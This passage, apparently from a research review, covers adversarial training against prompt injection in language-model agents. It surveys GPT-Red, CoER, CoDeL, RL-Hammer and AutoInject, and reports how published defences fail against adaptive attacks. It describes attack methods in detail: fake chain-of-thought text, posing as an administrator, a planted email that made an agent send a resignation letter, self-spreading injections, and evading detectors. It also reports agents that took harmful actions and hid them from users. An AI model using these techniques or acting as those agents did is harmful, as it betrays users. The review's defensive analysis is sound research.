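
The final stage accounts for most of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues ran their trained attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and kept the runs in which those models resisted the attack and finished the task. The small agent then learned to imitate 5,760 examples, most of them from these runs. In a separate comparison, adaptive attacks succeeded against the reinforcement-trained agent 9.0 per cent of the time after it learned from examples collected under fixed attacks, but only 0.25 per cent of the time after it learned from examples collected under trained attackers. The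 learned attackers were therefore more useful for producing examples than for training the agent directly.

This training method needs a teacher that is already robust. Only 0.4 per cent of the adaptive attacks succeeded against the teacher, GLM-5.2, before anyone trained the smaller agent. A company that wants to protect its strongest model may not have such a teacher.

The 0.2 per cent rate was also measured against CoER's own attacker. On another benchmark, AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks, reinforcement learning lowered the attack success rate from 37.4 to 15.8 per cent, and imitation lowered it only to 14.1 per cent. The tasks differ as well as the attacker, but the imitation stage seems to have given much narrower protection than the main results suggest. Zhang and colleagues also trained their attacker further against the finished agent, and its success rate never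 exceeded 0.6 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from.

CoDeL's attacker searches a tree of possible injections without updating any weights. The tree is organised by when the text appears, what method it uses and how it is worded. The search returns most often to branches that have succeeded against the defender, and a language model writes new candidates. The search favours attacks that take effect several steps after the agent reads them. Yang and colleagues chose this preference after rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks to fit plausibly into the user's workflow. The rewritten attacks had the same goals, but their success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 6 to 21 per cent.

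CoDeL lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 36.4 to 4.2 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. Training against a fixed set of attacks lowered it to 9.7 per cent. Injections from AutoDojo and ASPI, two outside tests that adapt their attacks to the defence, succeeded against the CoDeL agent in 8.1 and 12.4 per cent of cases respectively. Those rates are two to three times the AgentDojo figure, but lower than those for the other defences Yang and colleagues tried.

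MAGIC's results are mixed. On one set of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time against the defender trained with a frozen attacker and 19.8 per cent against the defender trained with a learning attacker. The first defender also refused more harmless requests, so some of its apparent robustness may come from a general tendency to refuse.

### ChatGPT Atlas

Before it announced GPT-Red, OpenAI had used a similar method on ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to hijack this agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacker could send several successive drafts to a simulator, which ran the agent on each one and returned the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI does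 not show users the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

Some of the attacks it found led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. By December 2025, OpenAI had retrained the agent against the new attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the change, so the post is evidence that the method is practical for a real product but does not show how much protection it gives.

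### How GPT-Red trains

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, extended this approach to many more kinds of task and used far more compute. In their threat model for indirect injections, the attacker can change one tool response, or a few unprivileged files that the defender will read. For example, the attacker can replace a search result or edit a downloaded market report, but cannot change the file in which a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent.

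The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter. It cannot see the defender's weights, but it can query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it also sees the defender's whole run and the probabilities of the tokens the defender produced. Someone who plants text on a public web page would normally know much less.

Wallace and colleagues built most of the training scenarios from tasks they already used to teach models ordinary skills, including web research, email, calendars, tool calls and coding. Some scenarios let the attacker place instructions inside an image. Training repeats these steps:

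1. The program picks a task, the starting files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker saves a draft in a file, tests it on the defender, reads the result and revises it. It can also write code to test many variants at once.
4. The attacker submits its final version, and the program discards the trial runs. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
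5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program works out a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In an indirect injection, the attacker earns its reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal. The defender earns its reward only if it ignores the injection and completes the user's task. As in ARLAS, both lose if the defender ignores the injection but fails the task. Direct injections are often simpler to score, because code can check whether the defender broke a rule. In these, one side's gain is usually the other's loss. For jailbreaks, the attacker's reward depends on how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible.

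In a separate experiment with a frozen attacker, revising one attack based on the defender's responses succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. TAP also revises attacks this way, but GPT-Red learns from its successes across tasks as well.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI can spread this compute over several models because one attacker can supply training data for all of them.

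### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow style of attack. Every success earns the same reward, so once a style works, training makes it more common. The defender then trains mostly on that style.

When an attacker faces several defenders with different strengths, it can earn more reward by adapting its attack to each one. Suppose there are nine defenders and one style of attack beats three of them. An attacker that always uses that style gets a third of the available reward, while one that first works out which defender it faces and then chooses a suitable attack can get nearly all of it.

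Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Whether an attack worked often depended on the defender, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for individual weaknesses. CoER's results are consistent with this. Its attacker was strongest when both sides trained against past opponents, with a success rate of 66 per cent against the original model, compared with 58 and 63 per cent when only one side did. Neither experiment measures how much using more defenders helps the model that later learns from the attacks.

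In another experiment, a smaller GPT-5 model trained against one of three attackers: a frozen model that wrote attacks without testing them, a frozen model that could test and revise its drafts, or a model that learned by self-play. Training against the self-play attacker gave the fastest improvement and the best final resistance to direct injections in held-out tests. Later versions of this attacker also did better against nearly all earlier versions of the defender, so there was little sign that the two sides were cycling through the same strategies. Attackers trained against a frozen defender learned to beat that defender but did worse against others.

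### How good an attacker is it?

Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition on indirect injection. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did best, with a success rate of 84 per cent compared with 13 per cent for people, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026). Some of that difference comes from GPT-Red's ability to query its target. Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of new kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

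GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 for sale at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. In the successful message, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator. This fits the earlier evidence that many injections work because an agent misjudges who has authority.

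### What happened to GPT-5.6

The latest model among GPT-Red's defenders was GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for the reinforcement learning stage of GPT-5.6. Weaker versions of the attacker had supplied training data for every production model since GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.1 serves as the baseline from before self-play.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Could the attacker query GPT-5.6? | Result |
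|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain held out of training | GPT-Red | No | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | A related attacker that specialised in them | No | Resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Original attacks from the competition | People | No | Resisted 100%, after correction of one grading error |

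In the second test, GPT-Red did progressively worse against each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards. The models did not have the extra safeguards that surround them in products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But the figure is an average over attempts, and an attacker may get more than one. If attempts were independent, 20 of them with a 4 per cent chance each would succeed at least once with probability

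1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56 per cent

Real attempts on the same scenario are likely to fail or succeed together, which would lower this number. GPT-Red also had not trained against GPT-5.6. KataGo, too, looked safe against its old adversary until researchers trained the adversary against the new version, and even nine rounds of defence did not fix the problem.

A fake chain-of-thought attack imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so that the model treats the planted text as its own conclusions. Ye and colleagues found the same attack independently. The largest improvement that Wallace and colleagues report, from 5.2 to 95.9 per cent, spans several model generations that differ in more than their safety training. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.5, on a benchmark of direct injections.

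The test with human attacks is the only one of the four in which neither GPT-Red nor a related model wrote the text. Competitors wrote these attacks for earlier models and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6, which makes its perfect score less impressive. GPT-5.6 also improved on TensorTrust, a collection of direct injections from an online game. Both results show resistance to known human attacks, but they give little evidence of resistance to a person who can study the new model and try again.

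### Transfer to new tasks

The held-out tests are the best evidence on whether the protection extends beyond the training data. Wallace and colleagues trained on the half of GPT-Red's attacks that succeeded least often and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and excluded agentic coding from GPT-5.6's injection training. Resistance rose above 50 per cent in all of these tests.

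GPT-5.6's robustness transferred much better than the small experiments would suggest. It resisted most of the stronger attacks it met in an unfamiliar kind of work. In the small experiments, Atari agents trained on tiny pixel changes became worse at handling blur and rotation, and moving an attack string to the start of a text defeated FAR.AI's classifiers. Variety in training is a likely reason for the difference. ARLAS, which trained on short web tasks with a single type of malicious goal, gained less than a point on AgentDojo.

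However, the same attacker, GPT-Red, was used in both training and testing. GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, which would help in a new domain but not necessarily against a new attacker. CoER's 14.1 per cent on AgentLAB shows how large that difference can be. In GPT-5.6's hardest held-out test, close to half of the attacks may still have worked.

Of the findings from small benchmarks, the value of a trained adversary has the most support in language-model agents. OpenAI's comparison of three teachers clearly favours a trained adversary, and CoER and CoDeL both report that defenders learn more from attacks that adapt to them than from fixed ones. The size of the benefit varies, and CoDeL obtained it by search alone. The benefit seems to depend on attacks that keep changing as the defender improves, whether or not a second model is learning.

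Training directly under attack also worked better for language-model agents than for the walking robots, which barely learned to walk that way. A pretrained language model can already do much of the task before the attacks begin. ARLAS and CoER still had to train their attackers by imitation first.

### OpenAI's own limits

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". They trained GPT-Red less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks than on other attacks, and they plan to extend all three. Some of their test cases have wrong or ambiguous labels, so a perfect score is not always possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI keeps the attacker in-house, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiments.

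In its earlier post on Atlas, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aimed to find attacks before outsiders did and to make them harder to carry out. New kinds of attack have continued to appear since GPT-5.6. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that GPT-Red had found injections that spread like a computer worm, with agents copying the injections they read into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw this only in simulated tool calls, and it plans to train future models to resist these injections.

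## Do trained defences hold when attackers adapt to them?

Defences in robust reinforcement learning have often looked stronger than they were. When Zhang and colleagues added a learned adversary to their tests, the worst return on Hopper for agents trained with the smoothness regulariser fell by about a quarter. A new adversary also beat KataGo even after nine rounds of defensive training.

The drop has been larger for language models. Attacks adapted to the defence have raised success rates from a few per cent to over 90 per cent against most of the published defences that researchers have re-tested. People can still break the strongest commercial models, though it takes many more attempts. Limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model could contain the damage, but few people have seriously attacked such systems yet.

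### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences' developers had usually tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general search programs not adjusted to the defence.

Every attacker in the new tests followed the same loop: propose an attack, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and use them to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

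- Search: a language model rewrites promising attacks, using feedback from a second model that scores them.
- Reinforcement learning: a language model tries an attack, sees the response and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions for each test case, and GRPO updates its weights.
- Gradients: GCG, which they used against only one defence because gradient attacks on text are still unreliable.
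- People: more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt.

The table gives the best automated result for each defence.

| Defence | What it does | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the text the model should trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
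| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Search | Above 90% |
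| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret dummy task | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2 per cent against Meta-SecAlign.

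People defeated every challenge in the contest. In a selected group of scenarios, people succeeded in all of them, while the search program succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people because it combines the efforts of hundreds of them.

These results are stronger evidence against some kinds of adversarial training than others. The three trained defences in the table learned mostly from attacks their developers had prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that this approach had already failed for image classifiers, which became meaningfully robust only when training kept optimising the attacks against the current model. ATLA, CoER and GPT-Red all train this way, but none of them was in the test.

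Nasr and colleagues also chose to test only whether an attacker with plenty of compute would break each defence, not how hard it was to break.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to turn a malicious goal into a prompt injection. Their attacker, RL-Hammer, earns a reward of 1 if the target makes the tool call the attacker intended with the right details, and 0 otherwise. It needs no access to the target's weights.

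A well-defended target almost never makes the call the attacker wants, so the attacker has few successes to learn from. RL-Hammer trains its attacker against an easily fooled model and a robust one at the same time, with partial credit for fooling either. Some attacks that work on the easily fooled model also work on the robust one, and the attacker can start learning from those. The attackers in ARLAS and CoER instead learned from examples first.

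The table gives success rates on 100 malicious goals that were not in the training data. The middle column is the best result from an attacker that had not trained on that target.

| Target | Before training | Trained on other targets | Trained on this target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 63% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 7% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 1% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 56% | 92% |
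| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 36% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 38% | 77% |

Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reached an attack success rate of at least 80 per cent on every target, but their figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are lower. Its attacks also got past three of four injection detectors without being trained to evade them, and past all four once the reward included avoiding detection.

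GPT-5 stands out because attackers trained on other models almost never fooled it, so breaking it with this method required training on GPT-5 itself. That training takes about 99,000 attempts (eight at each of 310 training goals, repeated 40 times), which a provider might well notice. After that, new attacks take very little effort. The attacking model often settled on a fixed template that worked for many goals, which someone could reuse without running the model. GPT-5 came out before OpenAI began using GPT-Red's attacks in training, so its failure is not evidence about whether training on those attacks works.

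*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramer, 2026) presents a related attacker called AutoInject, which treats writing an injection as a Markov decision process. The state consists of the attacker's goal, the user's task and the tokens written so far, and each action adds one token. AutoInject receives a reward only after the finished text has been run against the agent. Unlike the learned adversary in the robot experiments, it uses a whole episode of its own to write a single attack.

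AutoInject also works around the shortage of successes, using a learned scoring rule that compares each new attempt with the best one so far. This lets the attacker distinguish failed attempts that came close from those that did not. On AgentDojo, AutoInject did better than ready-made templates, GCG and TAP across several commercial models. It also broke the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, against which the templates failed completely.

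### When the ranking of defences changes

A weak test can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to behave as if an injection were not there, an idea similar to the smoothness regulariser.

The output method, BCT, trains the model to give the same answer to the attacked prompt as it originally gave to the clean one. The activation method, ACT, compares the model's internal activity instead:

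loss = sum over layers and positions of ‖h(attacked prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h is the activity of the model being trained, and h₀ is the activity of the original model. The sum typically covers about six tokens just before the answer, which are identical in both prompts.

Shah and colleagues then used GRPO to train a separate attacker against each version of five reasoning models. The attackers fooled the undefended versions nearly every time. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark had succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time against BCT and 29.6 per cent against ACT. The trained attackers succeeded 57.4 per cent of the time against BCT and 37.0 per cent against ACT, so BCT became the weaker defence.

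The fixed and adaptive tests used different tasks, so the size of each increase is uncertain. ACT was the more robust of the two methods against trained attackers on four of the five models, but neither protected Gemma-4-E4B-it. The attacker only had to make the model print a certain phrase, which is easier than getting an agent to make a precise tool call.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests with human attackers. In a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

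An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. The competitors could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, an advantage that real attackers usually lack, but each attack had to work within a single turn of the conversation.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the model also hid it, so the models took harmful actions more often than these rates show. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts.

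General ability explained little of the difference in how often attacks succeeded against each model. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85 per cent on those questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. The Claude and GPT models were the most robust families. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against larger models, with rates of 0.5 per cent for Opus, 1.0 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Haiku. These patterns suggest that a developer's training methods matter more than the model's capability.

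The organisers also tested a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44 to 81 per cent on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks on robust models exploit weaknesses that many models share. But part of the effect may come from the scenarios. Opus failed in only about a third of them, and if those scenarios were easy to attack on any model, attacks from them would appear to transfer well.

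Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with almost no changes. One group of 63 nearly identical texts from a single competitor succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### What a 0.5 per cent success rate means

If tries were independent, an attacker with 1,000 of them and a 0.5 per cent chance each time would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent

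The odds would pass one half at the 139th try. But the attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 were far from independent. All the successes came from 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, while the other 24 had none. If competitors spread their 12,000 or so attempts evenly, the success rate was about 1.4 per cent in the 13 vulnerable scenarios. An attacker with 1,000 tries at a single scenario, chosen at random, would then almost certainly succeed if it was one of the 13. If the rest are truly safe, the overall chance is

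13/37 ≈ 35 per cent

The other scenarios may not be safe. About 7,800 failures in a row are consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.04 per cent. That would raise the overall chance to at most 56 per cent, still far below 99.3 per cent.

This calculation also leaves out how attempts depend on each other. One person's attempts are often variations on the same idea and fail for the same reason, while the competition pooled the ideas of hundreds of people. A skilled attacker learns from failures and should do better than average. An attack that has worked once is also likely to work again. When attacks were repeated on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, they succeeded at least half the time. The first success may be hard to get, but the attacker can then try the same text on many users.

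### Results in system cards

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's own report on how it tested the model, shows how much the number of attempts matters. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on the model as it operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

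If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6 per cent after eight attempts. The attacker actually needed up to 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. The result is also much worse than the 1.1 per cent that competitors achieved against Claude Opus 4.5 in computer use. But the two tests had different attackers and different rules for success, so comparing rates across tests can be very misleading.

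Later cards report lower rates, at least for coding. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, released in June, compared with 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41 per cent is the rate per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker would have a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition, but that its scores on coding and computer use fell between those of two earlier models.

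OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap for GPT-5.6.

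These figures are already out of date. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November. Newer models are not always more robust. In tests, two kinds of adaptive jailbreak succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 5.8 per cent against the older Opus 4.8, but 8.2 per cent against Fable 5.1. Disguises from fixed templates, by contrast, worked at most 0.2 per cent of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model.

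### Always broken, or harder to break?

This evidence can be read as showing that defences always fail given enough effort. All 12 published defences failed, as did all 13 models in the competition. Successful attacks in the competition kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Nasr and colleagues add that no experiment can prove a defence robust, because a test can at most fail to break it.

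The other reading is that breaking a model takes more effort than it used to. Competitors needed about 12 attempts for each success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. RL-Hammer needed an attacker trained on GPT-5 to break GPT-5, whereas attackers trained on other models often broke GPT-4o. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their sample of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16 per cent worked, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That last comparison overstates the newer model's robustness, because nobody in the competition had designed attacks for it.

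Defensive prompts, detectors and training on fixed attacks stopped old attacks but did little against attackers who could adapt. The strongest commercial models held up better, and in some scenarios they resisted hundreds of attempts by people competing for money. But a criminal who can automate attacks could easily make 200 attempts, and a text that works against the most robust model will often work against the others too.

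Few of these studies report how much time, compute and access each success took. A success rate at a fixed number of tries gives little evidence of whether the cost of an attack is rising faster than the value of what an agent can access, such as a bank account. FAR.AI's classifier experiments at least suggest that defenders have to increase their compute faster than attackers do.

### Limits outside the model

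Another kind of defence accepts that an injection may fool the model and restricts what the agent can do as a result. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known example. It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make and how their results fit together.
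2. A reading model extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted text. It cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the call against a set of security rules.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send the agenda in Dana's latest email to the team. The planning model writes steps to find the email, extract the agenda and send it. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent doesn't forward it, because the plan has no such step and the reading model can't add one. If the user instead asks the agent to send a report to an address given in the email, the address comes from an untrusted source, and a rule can block the call or require the user to confirm it.

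Other systems, such as FIDES, track trust with labels. They apply an old principle of computer security, under which untrusted data must not control trusted actions:

trust level of a result = lowest trust level among its inputs

A sensitive tool call runs only if everything that influenced it is trusted enough. Progent is simpler and checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs.

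The guarantee is easy to write in the notation used earlier for injections. Let f be the text that the attacker cannot touch and z the text that it controls. If the rules permit only a set of actions A(f), which depends on f alone, then for every possible z

harm from one action ≤ the greatest harm that any action in A(f) can do

The bound doesn't depend on the length of z, how cleverly the attacker searches, or the size of the network, because the software checks the action without analysing the model that chose it. The certificates for robot policies, by contrast, became useless in large networks.

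The bound depends on the rules. If the rules let the agent pay any supplier, a false invoice can still lead to a payment. An attacker can also corrupt the content of a permitted action, for example by putting the wrong time in the agenda. Some requests, such as "do what the client asks in this email", let the untrusted text influence what the agent does next. A system must refuse these requests, keep asking the user, or give up much of its protection. These systems also can't determine whether a claim in an email is true, which is the problem that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian identified.

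Several of these systems stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. But researchers warned in 2026 that CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and two similar systems, RTBAS and FORGE, had been tested only on fixed sets of injections. The 12 broken defences had also looked strong on tests of this kind. The warning is slightly too broad, since Progent's developers had also tried an adaptive attack of their own.

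An independent test repeated and extended that analysis on AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. Progent lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written by hand to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. The handwritten attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the fixed ones. The test also used a single attack template and a small model. A harder test would train an attacker, as RL-Hammer and AutoInject do, and reward it for finding harmful actions that Progent's rules allow.

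## How much ordinary performance does robustness cost at larger scale?

CaMeL and similar systems protect an agent partly by blocking actions, including some that its user wants. Robust training can also make an agent perform worse when nobody is attacking it. On small benchmarks, this loss ranged from nothing to half of the clean return, and some robust agents outperformed ordinary ones. Insufficient training caused part of the loss, and that part should shrink with scale. For language-model agents, the performance loss that is hardest to remove occurs when a user wants the agent to act on instructions somebody else wrote.

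### Clean returns on robots and Atari games

Liang and colleagues compared WocaR with earlier methods on the same tasks. The following changes in clean return are relative to ordinary training and come from their figures. The ATLA agents combine an LSTM with the smoothness penalty, and there is no version of ATLA for these Atari agents.

| Task | Ordinary return | Smoothness regulariser | ATLA | WocaR |
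|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | +17% | +4% | +14% |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 0% | −14% | −7% |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −49% | −13% | −15% |
| Ant | 5,687 | −25% | −6% | −2% |
| Pong | 21 | 0% | – | 0% |
| Freeway | 34 | −12% | – | −8% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | −5% | – | −7% |
| RoadRunner | 45,527 | −2% | – | −3% |

The RoadRunner differences are well within the variation between episodes, but the HalfCheetah losses are far too large to be noise. These results were also measured after tuning. When Zhang and colleagues used their largest smoothness regulariser weight on Hopper, the clean return fell to 1,436, less than half that of an ordinary agent.

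Some of the largest gains come from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, in which the regulariser raised the clean return on Humanoid by 21 or 26 per cent, depending on how they searched for the worst false observation. They also added it to DDPG, a training algorithm whose policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities. The version with convex relaxation raised the return by 52 per cent on Ant and 143 per cent on Walker2d.

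The DDPG gains partly reflect a weak starting point. Ordinary DDPG had a return of only 1,487 on Ant, and the regulariser raised it to 2,254, still less than half of ordinary PPO's. With PPO, the same kind of penalty lowered the return on Ant by a quarter, so the regulariser seems to help most where ordinary training works poorly.

Crude adversarial training greatly reduced ordinary performance and gave little protection. Zhang and colleagues trained Atari agents with attacks on half of the frames. In Pong, the score without attacks fell from 21 to 10, and the score under attack was still −21, the lowest possible.

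Whether a cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker is present in a share q of episodes, robust training raises the average return when

q > (clean return lost) / (clean return lost + return gained under attack)

Based on each agent's worst result in Liang and colleagues' tests, the smoothness regulariser is worth using on HalfCheetah once attacks occur in 52 per cent of episodes, and WocaR once they occur in 18 per cent. On Ant, the threshold for WocaR is about 1.6 per cent.

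### The part that more training can remove

A robust policy has to act well across a region around each observation. Learning this may take a larger network, more data or more training steps. An agent that gets too little of any of these will lose clean performance, even if the task allows a policy to have both robustness and high clean performance.

Liang and colleagues show how much the number of training steps matters. They trained ATLA and RADIAL for as few steps as WocaR needs, then for the longer periods those methods normally use. The percentages are again relative to ordinary PPO.

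| Task | ATLA, short training | ATLA, full training | RADIAL, short training | RADIAL, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +3% | +4% | +16% | +18% |
| Walker2d | −40% | −14% | −52% | +17% |
| HalfCheetah | −32% | −13% | −34% | −34% |
| Ant | −25% | −6% | −23% | −11% |

More training recovered over half of the ordinary performance that ATLA lost on three tasks. It turned RADIAL's large loss on Walker2d into a gain but made no difference on HalfCheetah. Ordinary PPO might also have improved with extra training steps, so the comparison in the full-training columns slightly favors the robust methods.

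The choice of network also matters, because ATLA's agents use an LSTM and the ordinary agents in these tables do not. Compared with the ordinary LSTM agents in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 results, the ATLA agents earned 10 per cent more reward on HalfCheetah and 38 per cent more on Walker2d, but 6 per cent less on Ant.

KataGo's loss of strength after nine rounds of defence was probably also a practical cost. Among language models, FAR.AI's classifiers kept their accuracy on clean inputs through adversarial training, and ToolRL-DR did about as well as ToolRL on undisturbed tasks. These results fit the idea that the practical cost shrinks with scale, but none comes from measuring it across a wide range of sizes in an agent under attack.

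### A conflict that scale cannot remove

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees one strong clue and d weak ones:

- The strong clue equals y in 95 per cent of cases and −y in the rest.
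- Each weak clue equals η × y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak clue matches the label only 51 per cent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 clues reduces the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a model that relies on the weak clues.

An attacker who can shift every number by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak clue from 0.03 × y to −0.03 × y, so that the average points to the wrong label 99.9 per cent of the time. The same shift is far too small to flip the strong clue. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack, so robustness lowers accuracy by about five points.

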